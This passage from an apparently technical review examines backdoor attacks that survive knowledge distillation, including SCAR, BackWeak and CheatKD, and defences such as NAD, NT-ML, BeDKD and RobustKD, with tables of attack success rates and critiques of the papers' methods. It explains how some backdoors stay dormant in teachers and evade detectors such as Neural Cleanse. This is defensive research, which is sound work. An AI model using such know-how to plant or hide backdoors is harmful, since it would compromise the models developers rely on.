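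| ImageNet subset | Relation-based | 2.12 | 91.96 | 62.61 | 61.18 |

The attack is clearly weaker on the ImageNet subset. It also lowers the teacher's clean accuracy more there, to 64%, compared with 70% for a clean teacher. On CIFAR-10 the difference is less than two points. A developer would notice the loss only if they knew what accuracy to expect. With two other teacher architectures, VGG-19 and ViT, the CIFAR-10 students had ASRs between 73% and 99.7%. Chen and colleagues do not report error bars, so small differences between students may be noise.

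The choice of distillation data affects backdoor transfer more than the loss settings do. When Chen and colleagues varied the weight of the distillation loss from 1 to 5, MobileNet-V2 students kept an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 94%. ASR fell to between 55% and 76% when the students were distilled on CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 but different images. The CIFAR-10 teacher classified only 69% of the new images correctly, so weakening the backdoor this way would sacrifice accuracy.

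It is unclear how much of the student's ASR comes from the teacher. The attacker starts from a pattern that already fools a clean teacher and its student, and *BackWeak* raises the same doubt about older triggers. In one comparison, Chen and colleagues trained the teacher to resist the pattern, without simulating distillation, and its MobileNet-V2 students still had an ASR of 80% to 84%. The full attack reached an ASR of only about 1% when a white square replaced the pattern.

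Students of a clean teacher would be the obvious control. The paper lists an ASR of exactly 0 for all of them, but this can hardly have been measured with the SCAR trigger, because a student with 92% accuracy would mistake a few images for the target class even without a trigger. Whether the trigger also fools these students matters for understanding the attack, but less for the developer, whose student misclassifies triggered images either way.

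Chen and colleagues suggest that distillation on clean data transfers the teacher's knowledge of the task but not the knowledge that makes the teacher resistant to the trigger. Their supporting proof assumes that the student lacks the second kind of knowledge, so it can't show that this happens in practice.

### What detectors and cleaning methods achieved against SCAR

Chen and colleagues used Neural Cleanse to scan three CIFAR-10 teachers with backdoors targeting class 0. It gave class 0 an anomaly index of zero in all three, which in their table means that the trigger for that class was no smaller than the median. The highest index for any class was 1.15 in the ResNet-50 teacher and 1.02 in the ViT teacher. In the VGG-19 teacher, Neural Cleanse falsely flagged class 6, with an index of 2.01, and class 9, with an index of 2.10.

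A developer who rejects every flagged model would have rejected the VGG-19 teacher, though for the wrong reason. The alarms may be unrelated to the backdoor. Both scores are barely above the threshold, and Neural Cleanse flagged 18% of the clean CIFAR-10 models in the comparison by Yu and colleagues. Chen and colleagues did not scan a clean VGG-19 model for comparison, so it is harder to tell whether the backdoor caused the alarms.

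For SCALE-UP, the researchers used their own triggered images and plotted the teacher's confidence as the pixels grew brighter. In an ordinary backdoored model, confidence in triggered images would stay high. In this teacher, it fell at least as fast as it did for clean images.

Five further detectors also failed:

| Detector | What it looks for | Result on SCAR teachers |
|---|---|---|
| BTI-DBF | A trigger reconstructed from the model's features | Named class 2 for ResNet-50 and VGG-19, and no class for ViT |
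| BAN | A target class that emerges when the weights are disturbed | Named four different classes in five runs on ResNet-50, never class 0 |
| A2D | Unusual sensitivity to adversarial noise | Low sensitivity in five runs on ResNet-50 |
| MDTD | Images unusually far from the model's decision boundary | Missed most triggered images |
| TED | Images that take an unusual path through the model's layers | Missed most triggered images |

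The failures of Neural Cleanse, BTI-DBF and BAN are more informative than those of SCALE-UP, MDTD and TED. The first three methods search the model for a hidden target class, and none of them found the right one. The other three look for images that set off a backdoor, and they have almost nothing to detect because the teacher classifies nearly all triggered images correctly.

Cleaning the teacher did not remove the backdoor either. Chen and colleagues cleaned the ResNet-50 teacher with Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) or fine-pruning, both established methods, and then distilled it into MobileNet-V2 students. After NAD, the students' attack success rate (ASR) was between 89% and 99.9%, although the teacher had lost four points of clean accuracy. After fine-pruning, it was between 97% and 99.5%. The teacher's ASR rose from 1.5% to 9.6% after NAD and to 5.9% after fine-pruning, perhaps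 because the cleaning damaged whatever kept the backdoor dormant. By contrast, the teachers in *BackWeak* evade some detectors but remain vulnerable to NAD.

SampDetox, which cleans the input images, reduced the finished students' attack success rate from almost 100% to between 53% and 76%, but it also lowered their clean accuracy by seven to nine points.

### Scanning a trial student

A scan that finds nothing is some evidence that no small trigger changes the teacher's predictions. This is mainly useful if outsiders can add examples to the distillation data, because distillation on clean data removes most ordinary backdoors anyway. The scan is little evidence against a backdoor like SCAR, which takes effect only in the student, which has not been trained yet.

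The developer could create such a model by distilling a trial student, then scan that instead. Nobody appears to have published a test of this. Chen and colleagues advise testing every student, arguing that the backdoor is active there and a detector therefore has a chance of finding it. However, they do not report running a backdoor detector on any student.

Existing scanners might still miss the backdoor in a SCAR student. Neural Cleanse looks for a small mask, while the SCAR trigger covers the whole image. DFBScanner looks for traces that triggered images leave in the final layer during training, but a SCAR student trains only on clean images. If the trigger also fools students of clean teachers, a scanner may find little difference between them and SCAR students.

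The trial student would also have to resemble the final one closely. On the ImageNet subset, the attack success rate ranged from 53% to 92% depending on the student's architecture and the type of distillation. The CINIC-10 results suggest that a student that learns less from the teacher also acquires less of the backdoor, so a short trial could miss a backdoor that the final student would acquire. A trial with the same architecture, data and training length takes as much compute as training the final student, so the developer might as well scan the final student instead. Shorter trials could still help compare several candidate teachers, as long as the developer does not treat a clean result as proof that a teacher is safe.

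To test the idea, researchers could distil students from SCAR teachers and from clean teachers of the same architectures, then compare how often scanners flag each group. The clean group is essential because Neural Cleanse often flags clean models. Even a good result would apply only to image classifiers, because Neural Cleanse works through a fixed list of classes and a language model that writes free text has no such list.

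## Cleaning the teacher before distillation

A developer who cannot rule out a backdoor by scanning the teacher can try to remove it without finding it first. Most cleaning methods retrain the teacher on a small set of trusted examples, so that it stops responding to the trigger but keeps its other abilities. Researchers usually measure the result on the cleaned model. Few experiments also measure the student's attack success rate (ASR), which matters more to a developer who distils.

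### Fine-tuning and fine-pruning

Fine-tuning continues the teacher's training on clean, correctly labelled examples. None of them contains the trigger, so the loss is the same whether or not the model still responds to it. The backdoor disappears only if fine-tuning happens to change the weights that support it.

In fine-pruning, the developer runs clean examples through the model, removes the neurons that stay inactive, and fine-tunes the rest to recover lost accuracy. This assumes that the backdoor relies on neurons that ordinary inputs rarely activate. If the backdoor shares neurons with the main task, pruning either leaves it in place or damages the model. Huo and Wolter, in *NT-ML* (2025), limit the damage by pruning only until accuracy has dropped by about five points. They gave each method they compared 5% of the training set as clean, labelled examples, or about 2,500 images for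 CIFAR-10.

### Neural Attention Distillation

Li, Lyu and colleagues introduced Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) in 2021. It uses distillation as the cleaning tool:

1. The developer copies the suspect model and fine-tunes the copy on clean examples.
2. The developer freezes the copy and trains the suspect model on the same examples, both to classify them correctly and to match the copy's attention maps.

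Papers on NAD call the copy the teacher and the suspect model the student. Here the suspect model is the teacher that the developer wants to distil later, so "copy" and "suspect model" are clearer.

An attention map shows where in an image a layer is most active. The layer's features $F$ consist of several channels, each a grid of activations. The map adds up their squares at each position:

$$A(F)_{hw} = \sum_{c} F_{chw}^2$$

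The loss combines the cross-entropy on the correct label with the distance between the two models' maps, summed over chosen layers $l$:

$$L = \mathrm{CE} + \beta \sum_l \left\| \frac{A(F^l_{\text{copy}})}{\|A(F^l_{\text{copy}})\|_2} - \frac{A(F^l_{\text{suspect}})}{\|A(F^l_{\text{suspect}})\|_2} \right\|_2$$

Dividing each map by its length removes differences in overall strength, so only the pattern counts. The weight $\beta$ sets how much the maps matter relative to the labels.

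Suppose a layer has two channels with a two-by-two grid each. For one clean image, the copy's channels and attention map are

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix},\; \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} \;\Rightarrow\; A=\begin{pmatrix}8&0\\4&1\end{pmatrix}$$

and those of the suspect model are

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\; \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&2\end{pmatrix} \;\Rightarrow\; A=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\1&8\end{pmatrix}$$

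Both maps have a length of $\sqrt{81} = 9$. After each map is divided by its length, its largest value is 0.89, in the top left corner for the copy and the bottom right for the suspect model. The distance between the resulting maps is 0.96, on a scale from 0 for identical patterns to 1.41 for patterns with no overlap. Training would shift the suspect model's activity away from the bottom right corner.

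NAD has two weaknesses. The copy is only as clean as fine-tuning could make it, and both models see only clean images. The backdoor's neurons may barely activate on those images, which leaves NAD little to correct. Han, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?*, suspect that this is why backdoors remained in their experiments.

### Results on ordinary backdoors

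Huo and Wolter planted six backdoors in image classifiers by poisoning the training data. BadNets, WaNet and BPP use wrongly labelled images, while Label-Consistent, Refool and Narcissus leave all labels correct. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) of the cleaned CIFAR-10 models, in per cent, with Huo and Wolter's own method, NT-ML, in the last column.

| Attack | No cleaning | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | NAD | NT-ML |
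|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 97.9 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| WaNet | 92.3 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| BPP | 99.2 | 2.2 | 27.1 | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| Label-Consistent | 100.0 | 54.4 | 42.1 | 44.9 | 1.9 |
| Refool | 90.7 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Narcissus | 86.5 | 14.1 | 46.3 | 13.3 | 9.0 |
| *Average clean accuracy* | 91.1 | 84.4 | 89.1 | 86.9 | 88.0 |

The three established methods work well against the older attacks but leave much of the Label-Consistent backdoor in place. NAD's results stay close to those of fine-tuning, as one would expect if the fine-tuned copy it learns from limits how well it can work.

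It is hard to choose among these methods in advance because their results vary by dataset. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning removed the BPP backdoor but fine-pruning did not. On GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, BPP's ASR was still 67% after fine-tuning and 64% after NAD, but 0.3% after fine-pruning. Accuracy loss also varies: NAD lowered accuracy by four points on CIFAR-10, 11 points on CIFAR-100 and almost nothing on GTSRB.

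### Cleaners that use the poisoned data

NT-ML relies on the fact that a backdoored model ranks the attacker's class first for a triggered image, but often ranks the true class second. Huo and Wolter first train a model normally on the untrusted data, then train a second model on the first one's output probabilities, leaving out the class each image is labelled with. For a wrongly labelled image, that is the attacker's class, so the second model learns only from how the first model ranks the other classes.

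This weakens the backdoor, lowering the average ASR on CIFAR-10 from 94% to 78%. The two models then train each other on clean examples. The second learns to match the first's outputs, which are more accurate on clean images, while the first learns to match the second's features, which respond less to the trigger. The second model is the cleaned one, and its average ASR is 3.3%.

The paper reports that NT-ML had the lowest attack success rate (ASR) on all three datasets, but on CIFAR-100 NAD's was slightly lower, at 3.3% against NT-ML's 3.9%. NT-ML lost only five points of accuracy there, compared with 11 for NAD.

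In *BeDKD*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2025) defend text classifiers by trying to find some of the poisoned examples and training the model against them. They copy the suspect model and fine-tune the copy on clean examples with deliberately wrong labels, while keeping its features close to the original's. The copy loses its ability to do the task but largely keeps the backdoor. The two models therefore disagree on clean examples but still give nearly the same output on poisoned ones. The method flags an example as poisoned if the average difference between the two models' class probabilities falls below a threshold.

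The cleaned model starts as another copy of the suspect one. Training then alternates between clean examples and the flagged ones. On clean examples, the model learns the correct labels and imitates the suspect model. On flagged examples, the same loss has the opposite sign, which pushes the model away from the attacker's label and from the suspect model's response. The method used 320 clean examples per class and 32 flagged ones.

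Wu and colleagues tested six attacks on classifiers built on BERT, a small language model, for film reviews, offensive tweets and news topics. The average attack success rate fell from 96–99% to below 2% on every dataset. Average clean accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly, but accuracy on offensive tweets dropped by about three points under two attacks. It rose by more than nine points under another attack, whose poisoned data had badly damaged the original model.

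They also tried ordinary distillation on clean examples, which left an average ASR of 93% for film reviews. This seems to contradict the finding that clean data remove most backdoors. The likely reason is that the student had the backdoor from the start. Their method initialises the student with the suspect model's weights, and this comparison may have done the same. A developer who initialises a student from parts of the teacher should therefore not count on clean distillation to remove a backdoor.

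NT-ML and BeDKD both need the poisoned training set as well as clean examples. They suit a developer who trains a teacher on other people's data, but a developer who has downloaded only the weights can't use either method as published.

### Cleaning a pre-trained encoder, then distilling it

Han and colleagues went further and distilled cleaned models into new ones. They worked with encoders, which learn from unlabelled images to turn an image into features. A developer then trains a small classifier on those features. They considered two attacks, BadEncoder, in which the supplier is malicious, and BASSL, in which the attacker only poisons the unlabelled images.

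The researchers cleaned each encoder with 5% of its training images, then used it to teach three kinds of student: the suspect encoder before cleaning, as in NAD; a new encoder with random weights; and a new encoder first trained briefly on the clean images. All the students had the same architecture as the teacher. The table shows percentages averaged over three classification tasks, with fine-tuning as the cleaning method.

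| Encoder | BadEncoder: ASR | BadEncoder: accuracy | BASSL: ASR | BASSL: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 99.2 | 75.9 | 62.0 | 72.8 |
| Fine-tuned, not distilled | 21.6 | 68.0 | 13.9 | 69.8 |
| Distilled into the suspect encoder | 27.5 | 69.5 | 9.3 | 70.7 |
| Distilled into a new encoder | 17.5 | 70.2 | 5.9 | 69.5 |
| Distilled into a briefly trained encoder | 15.3 | 68.8 | 8.9 | 70.2 |

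New encoders inherited less of the backdoor than the suspect encoder retained. Against BadEncoder, NAD did worse than fine-tuning alone. According to the abstract, distillation cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 80.87% to 27.51%, but 80.87% is the average over both attacks, while 27.51% is for BadEncoder only. Averaged over both attacks, NAD left an ASR of about 18%.

Some of the remaining ASR comes from correct classifications, because Han and colleagues count every triggered image that the classifier assigns to the target class, including images that belong there. On STL-10, a set of photographs in ten equally sized classes, a perfect classifier would score 10%. The new encoder scored 12% under BadEncoder, so little of the backdoor can remain. On SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, it scored 35%, which is harder to attribute to correct classifications.

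Other cleaning methods produced worse teachers than fine-tuning did. Under the BadEncoder attack, a new encoder distilled from a fine-pruned teacher classified 33% of the traffic signs correctly, compared with 71% when the teacher was fine-tuned. This result may not hold for fine-pruning in general, because Han and colleagues describe it as removing the most active neurons, the reverse of the usual procedure.

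Stronger attacks also kept a higher ASR after NAD-style distillation. With a trigger covering 15 by 15 pixels, about a quarter of a small image, ASR on STL-10 was still 36%. The ASR of BLTO, an attack that adjusts the trigger and the encoder's features together, fell only from 52% to 41%.

The study can't separate the effect of cleaning from that of distillation, because every new encoder was distilled from a cleaned teacher. Distilling a new encoder from the suspect encoder without cleaning it first, using the same clean images, would show whether cleaning was necessary.

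### A backdoor that survives distillation but not NAD

The attack in *BackWeak* is a harder test of cleaning because its backdoor survives distillation on clean data. The attacker gently fine-tunes a clean teacher so that the backdoor also slightly shifts the teacher's outputs on clean images, and the student copies this shift. The trigger is weak, which the paper defines as raising the share of images that a clean model assigns to the target class by no more than about ten percentage points.

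The attacker and the victim used separate halves of each training set. With a ResNet-34 teacher, student ASR on CIFAR-10 was 89% to 99.9% in eight of nine combinations of student and distillation method, and 61% in the ninth. On a 50-class subset of ImageNet, it was 70% to 99%. Students lost less than three points of clean accuracy. The four weakest CIFAR-10 results across all teachers came from ShuffleNet-V2 students.

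The researchers tried one detector, SCALE-UP, which could not tell triggered images from clean ones because the teacher's confidence fell in much the same way for both as the pixels grew brighter.

NAD removed the backdoor. The table shows CIFAR-10 results, in per cent, before and after cleaning for three teacher architectures and the students distilled from them.

| Teacher | Teacher ASR | Student ASR | ASR of a clean teacher's student | Teacher accuracy | Student accuracy |
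|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 99.97 → 5.8 | 97.5 → 3.3 | 3.7 | 88.0 → 70.7 | 89.8 → 85.7 |
| VGG-16 | 99.9 → 5.8 | 99.3 → 3.2 | 3.4 | 86.1 → 77.1 | 88.9 → 86.3 |
| RegNet-Y | 99.9 → 11.1 | 96.6 → 9.8 | 11.9 | 87.3 → 63.0 | 89.3 → 83.9 |

After the teachers were cleaned, the trigger worked no better on their students than on students of teachers that never had a backdoor. This is strong evidence that cleaning removed the backdoor, but it also lowered the teachers' clean accuracy by 9 to 24 points. Students lost only 3 to 5 points, probably because they also learned from the correct labels.

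A teacher damaged that much by cleaning may no longer be worth distilling. In another experiment, the researchers gave an uncleaned ResNet-34 teacher only a tenth of the weight in the student's loss and gave the labels the rest. The student reached 90.1% accuracy, over four points higher than the cleaned teacher's student, with an ASR of 18.5%. A developer with labels for the whole distillation set should therefore check whether a student trained on the labels alone would do just as well, since it could not inherit anything from the teacher. Lowering the temperature from 5 to 1 also reduced ASR, from 97% to 21%, and lowered accuracy by less than one point.

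### When the trigger also fools clean models

*BackWeak* argues that two earlier attacks, *Anti-Distillation Backdoor Attacks* (ADBA) and SCAR, owe much of their success to adversarial patterns that also fool clean models, rather than to a backdoor.

The control is the trigger's ASR on a clean model. Ideally, this model is a student that has a clean teacher but the same architecture, data and training method as the student under test. Only the difference in ASR between the two students can come from the backdoor. The next table makes this comparison, in per cent, for MobileNet-V2 students after response-based distillation.

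| Trigger and dataset | ASR, clean teacher's student | ASR, backdoored teacher's student | Accuracy, clean teacher's student | Accuracy, backdoored teacher's student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADBA, CIFAR-10 | 95.6 | 91.6 | 90.3 | 80.3 |
| ADBA, ImageNet subset | 0.8 | 62.0 | 76.3 | 52.0 |
| Weak trigger, CIFAR-10 | 3.7 | 97.5 | 90.3 | 89.8 |
| Weak trigger, ImageNet subset | 2.5 | 81.4 | 76.3 | 75.7 |

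On CIFAR-10, the ADBA trigger worked slightly better on the clean teacher's student than on the backdoored teacher's student, so backdooring the teacher did not make the trigger more effective. Weakening the trigger until it no longer affected a clean model reduced student ASR to between 7% and 19%.

The ImageNet results do not fit this explanation, since the trigger had no effect on clean models there, but they don't show a working backdoor either. The trigger raised the share of images the student assigned to the target class by only 18 points, which means the student chose this class for about 44% of images without any trigger. That rate and the loss of accuracy suggest that the attack had simply damaged the model. All of these figures come from the researchers' own version of ADBA, because the original code is not public, and the original might perform better.

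Experiments tested a simplified version of SCAR that trains the teacher to resist the trigger but leaves out the simulated distillation. They varied how much the trigger could change each pixel, out of 255 brightness levels.

| Largest change per pixel | Increase in target-class predictions, clean teacher (points) | Student ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14 | 4–5 |
| 16 | 70 | 30–34 |
| 24 | 88 | 61–69 |
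| 32 | 90 | 84–88 |

The teacher's ASR stayed below 2% throughout. The attack worked on students only when the trigger already fooled a clean teacher, and it failed completely with a weak trigger. This fits Chen and colleagues' suggestion that students do not learn the teacher's resistance to the trigger. The argument in *BackWeak* is convincing for the simplified attack but less complete for the full one, which had a higher ASR in the original experiments, so simulated distillation seems to help.

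Cleaning methods can only undo what an attacker has taught a model. Retraining can weaken a learned association between a trigger and a class, but if clean models make the same mistake, restoring the teacher to a clean state leaves the weakness in place. For SCAR, cleaning may even make the teacher more vulnerable by removing its resistance to the trigger, which would explain why the teacher's ASR rose after NAD and fine-pruning.

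A developer who does not know the trigger can't run the control directly. But if a scanner such as Neural Cleanse reconstructs a possible trigger, the developer can try it on a trusted model for the same task. If it causes that model to misclassify inputs too, cleaning the teacher is unlikely to help, and the developer needs to train the student to resist such patterns.

### Which cleaners researchers have tested on students

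The table lists tests of new students distilled from cleaned models separately from tests of the cleaned models alone. The encoder study's methods include adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), which removes neurons unusually sensitive to disturbance, and MOTH, which reconstructs a trigger and trains the model to ignore it.

| Cleaner | Data that the defender needs | Backdoors tested with a new student | Student ASR after cleaning |
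|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | Clean, labelled examples | Weak trigger | 3–10% |
| NAD | Clean, labelled examples | SCAR | 89–99.9% |
| Fine-pruning | Clean, labelled examples | SCAR | 97–99.5% |
| Fine-tuning, fine-pruning, ANP and MOTH, on encoders | Clean images without labels | BadEncoder and BASSL | 5–25% on average |
| NT-ML | Clean, labelled examples and the poisoned training set | None; cleaned model only | – |
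| BeDKD | Clean, labelled examples and the poisoned training set | None; cleaned model only | – |

The two NAD results fit the idea that cleaning removes learned associations but not shared weaknesses. However, NAD may have been applied more strongly to the weak-trigger teachers, which lost between nine and 24 points of accuracy, than to the SCAR teacher, which lost four. Applying NAD at the same strength to both kinds of teacher, with students of clean teachers as a control, would show how much of the difference in results comes from the triggers. *BackWeak* suggests that ADBA would also resist NAD, but does not test this.

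## Reducing feature variance during distillation

Cleaning a teacher can reduce its accuracy considerably, and the developer still has to distil it afterwards. RobustKD, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2024, combines cleaning with feature-based distillation by correcting the teacher's features that the student copies. The developer needs the teacher's weights and some clean, labelled images. The method is based on the observation that features vary more in backdoored models than in clean ones.

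### Feature variance as a sign of a backdoor

The variance of a feature vector $F$ with $n$ values is the average squared distance of the values from their mean $\bar F$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(F) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (F_i - \bar F)^2$$

If the features are (1, 2, 3, 2), their mean is 2 and their variance is (1 + 0 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.5. If a trigger raises the last value to 6, the mean becomes 3 and the variance becomes (4 + 1 + 0 + 9)/4 = 3.5, seven times as high. If the trigger instead lowers the third value to 2, the variance falls to 0.19. High variance therefore indicates that some neurons are much more active than others, which may or may not be due to a backdoor.

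Chen and colleagues passed 100 random examples through a clean CIFAR-100 model and through models backdoored with *CheatKD*, the latent backdoor attack or BadNets, which uses a simple patch as its trigger. They report that variance was at least 30% higher in all the backdoored models. They do not report how much variance differs between clean models, so it is hard to say how unusual a 30% rise is.

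The paper also does not state whether the 100 examples contained the trigger. This matters because RobustKD reduces variance on clean images, where a backdoor may leave no trace. According to the paper, a backdoored model concentrates on the part of the image that holds the trigger, while a clean model spreads its attention more widely, but this explanation only makes sense for triggered images.

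*UNIT* (2024) compared the activations of selected neurons on 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered images. The activations looked the same in a clean model, but in backdoored models the neurons were far more active on triggered images. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) describes the same pattern for a patch trigger on CIFAR-10.

Lee and colleagues identified the channels that contribute most to the target class when the trigger is present, then directly measured how much those channels contribute on 20,000 clean ImageNet images. For four ordinary backdoors, including BadNets, the top four channels ranked no higher than about the 21st percentile of all channels. For one of the four attacks, they ranked in the bottom 1%. A backdoor that relies on channels that contribute so little on clean images should add little variance there.

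If the models that Chen and colleagues measured behave in the same way, the 30% rise came from triggered images or from some other difference in how the models were trained. A developer without the trigger could not reproduce a rise caused by triggered images or interpret one caused by a training difference. Repeating the measurement with and without the trigger, on several clean and backdoored models, would show which cause is correct with little effort.

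### The mask and the losses

RobustKD has four steps:

1. The developer runs clean images through the teacher and averages the features at each layer that the student will copy. These averages are the starting point for a feature mask.
2. The developer adds the mask to the teacher's features $F$:

$$F' = F + p \cdot m$$

Here $p$ is a set of values the same size as $F$, and $m$, which the paper calls the mask threshold, is a single number that sets the strength of the mask.

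3. The developer adjusts the mask to minimise the sum of a variance loss and a cross-entropy loss:

$$L = \mathrm{Var}(F') - \sum_i y_i \log B(F')_i$$

   $B$ is the teacher's final layer, which turns the masked features into class probabilities, and $y$ is the correct label.

4. The student learns to match the masked features $F'$ instead of the original ones.

The cross-entropy loss is necessary because giving every feature the same value would reduce the variance to zero but leave the features with no information about the image. In their experiments, Chen and colleagues set $m$ to 0.2, optimised the mask for 40 rounds and distilled for 300.

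It is not obvious why this should remove a backdoor. The paper describes one mask per layer, built from averages over many images, so the mask adds the same values to every image's features. Let $\mu_i$ be the average of feature $i$ over the clean images $x$. The average variance after masking then has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\, \mathrm{Var}_i\big(F_i(x) + m p_i\big) = \mathrm{Var}_i\big(\mu_i + m p_i\big) + \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathrm{Var}_i\big(F_i(x) - \mu_i\big)$$

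The mask affects only the first part, which is zero when the mask cancels the differences between the averages. In the example above, suppose the average features are (1, 2, 3, 2). The best mask adds (1, 0, −1, 0), which turns an average image's features into (2, 2, 2, 2) and the triggered features (1, 2, 3, 6) into (2, 2, 2, 6). The variance of the triggered features falls from 3.5 to 3, but the value that the trigger raised is still 6.

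This calculation covers only the last layer and omits the cross-entropy loss. If masked features also pass through the rest of the teacher, a shift in an early layer could switch some later neurons on or off, with effects that differ between images. That might disrupt a backdoor. But no loss term targets the trigger, since the mask is trained without triggered images, so the case for RobustKD depends on its experimental results.

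### Results against ordinary feature distillation

The main experiments used *CheatKD* and the latent backdoor attack, the two attacks that had survived feature-based distillation in the paper's earlier tests. The table compares ordinary feature distillation with RobustKD. Its figures are percentages, averaged over four teacher–student pairs for CIFAR-100 and GTSRB and over two pairs for Flower-17 and ImageNet.

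| Dataset and attack | Student ASR, ordinary | Student ASR, RobustKD | Clean accuracy, ordinary | Clean accuracy, RobustKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, *CheatKD* | 93.0 | 6.7 | 80.9 | 78.0 |
| CIFAR-100, latent backdoor | 76.9 | 4.1 | 81.3 | 78.4 |
| GTSRB, *CheatKD* | 94.1 | 6.4 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| GTSRB, latent backdoor | 74.7 | 5.1 | 99.5 | 97.9 |
| Flower-17, *CheatKD* | 79.1 | 7.3 | 93.0 | 88.1 |
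| Flower-17, latent backdoor | 75.3 | 3.3 | 92.2 | 88.8 |
| ImageNet, *CheatKD* | 54.4 | 7.7 | 84.2 | 81.9 |
| ImageNet, latent backdoor | 49.6 | 6.4 | 83.3 | 82.4 |

The average ASR fell from 78% to 6% across all 24 combinations of attack and model pair, with a large drop on every dataset. The paper reports an average reduction of 85%, but its figures give a reduction of 72 percentage points, or 93% in relative terms.

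Chen and colleagues also state that ASR was below 10% in all cases, but one CIFAR-100 student in the same set of results had an ASR of 10.54%. Two more students, in a separate experiment, had ASRs of 13.32% and 10.94%. All three exceptions involve *CheatKD*. They are too small to change the overall conclusion, but a developer can't treat 10% as an upper limit.

The paper reports the drop in accuracy as about 4% in one place and 3% in another. The average over the 24 combinations is 2.5 points. The largest drop was six points, for a Flower-17 student, but that dataset's test set has only 170 images, so the drop amounts to about ten images.

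RobustKD may not lower accuracy on GTSRB at all. Six of the eight students trained by ordinary distillation are listed at 100.00% accuracy, which would mean they made no mistakes on 12,630 test images and outperformed their teachers. An earlier comparison in the paper, with the same attacks and model pairs, lists those students at 97% to 98.4%, and RobustKD's students match that accuracy.

It is also unclear how RobustKD compares with other defences. The abstract mentions four baselines and the conclusion claims a 75% improvement over the state of the art, but the listed baselines are three attacks and ordinary feature distillation, and the results include no other defence. The natural comparison would be with cleaning the teacher before distilling it. *BackWeak* did this with NAD and obtained a broadly similar result on a different attack and dataset.

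### Less backdoor or less teaching

The students that kept most of the backdoor also lost the least accuracy. The table shows the CIFAR-100 students of one teacher under *CheatKD*. The teacher is a wide residual network (WRN), an image classifier whose name gives its depth and width.

| Student of WRN 28-4 | Share of the teacher's parameters (%) | Accuracy lost with RobustKD (points) | Student ASR with RobustKD (%) |
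|---|---|---|---|
| WRN 16-4 | 47 | 1.1 | 13.3 |
| WRN 28-2 | 25 | 2.3 | 10.9 |
| WRN 16-2 | 12 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| ResNet 56 | 15 | 4.1 | 3.3 |

Chen and colleagues suggest that a student built like its teacher absorbs more of what the teacher knows, including any part of the backdoor that the mask leaves in place. The same figures would also fit a simpler explanation, in which the mask makes the teacher's features less useful, so the student relies more on the labels and learns less from the teacher overall, including less of the backdoor. *BackWeak* produced a similar effect without a mask by giving the teacher less weight in the student's loss.

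The evidence for the simpler account is modest. The pattern does not appear under the latent backdoor attack, where the WRN 16-4 student lost 1.2 points and had an ASR of 1.6%. Accuracy also differs by about a point between tables for the same pair of models, so the smaller gaps may be noise.

The paper lacks two controls that would help to separate the explanations. One is a student trained on the labels alone, which would show how much accuracy the teacher contributes. The other is a student trained by ordinary distillation, with the teacher's weight reduced until accuracy matches RobustKD's. If the second student had an equally low ASR, the mask would be unnecessary.

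### What the mask depends on

Chen and colleagues also tested each RobustKD loss separately on CIFAR-100. The variance loss alone removed more of the backdoor than the combined loss, but it typically lowered accuracy by about 6%, and by as much as 8%. Cross-entropy alone also defended well, leaving only 2% of the backdoor in the best case.

The second result casts doubt on the idea behind the method, because most of the backdoor disappears with cross-entropy alone, when nothing in the training reduces variance. Optimising any mask to keep the teacher accurate on clean images may be enough to disturb the features that carry the backdoor. Adding the variance loss seems to strengthen the effect, but the experiment does not show that high variance causes the backdoor to pass to the student.

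A comparison of two kinds of mask raises a similar doubt. The alternative mask partly replaces the features instead of adding to them:

$$F' = (1-m)\,F + p \cdot m$$

If $p$ holds the average features and $m$ is 0.2, the replacement mask moves every feature a fifth of the way towards its average. In the four-value example, the forced value would drop from 6 to 5.2. The additive mask gave better results overall, even though the replacement mask weakens a trigger's effect directly. Chen and colleagues think the replacement mask also damages useful knowledge in the original features.

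The choice of layers matters more than the choice of loss. Masking only the last layer left about 69% of the backdoor in a WRN 16-4 student, and around 20% even in the best case. Masking the last two layers helped, but still left at least 40% of the *CheatKD* backdoor in that student. Masking every layer that the student copies worked best against both attacks and is RobustKD's standard setting.

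This is to be expected in feature-based distillation, because the student imitates several layers separately and the backdoor can transfer through any layer left unmasked. A developer who applies RobustKD to a different architecture should therefore mask every layer used in the distillation loss, even though the paper defines the variance loss only for the last of these layers.

### Choosing the mask strength without the trigger

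The published algorithm has a practical flaw. It searches for the mask strength $m$ that gives the student the highest accuracy with the lowest ASR. In each round, it updates the masked features, trains the student on them and measures the student's accuracy and ASR. It stops when neither number changes by more than one millionth between rounds.

A developer can't measure attack success rate (ASR) without the trigger, and under the paper's threat model the defender has only clean images. The people RobustKD is meant to protect therefore can't run the search as published, although researchers who planted the backdoor themselves can.

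The stopping rule is also odd because its limit of one millionth requires the student to classify exactly the same number of test images correctly twice in a row. CIFAR-100 has 10,000 test images, so accuracy changes in steps of one ten-thousandth.

A developer could skip the search and fix $m$ in advance. When Chen and colleagues varied $m$ for a WRN 16-4 student, the defence was strongest at 0.1 and weakened as $m$ grew, but it still removed at least 70% of the backdoor. They say elsewhere in the paper that larger values make the method more effective, which contradicts this experiment. A fixed value of 0.1 or 0.2 would probably work reasonably well against the same attacks. It is unknown whether it would suit a different backdoor or model, because the researchers had access to the trigger when they chose these values.

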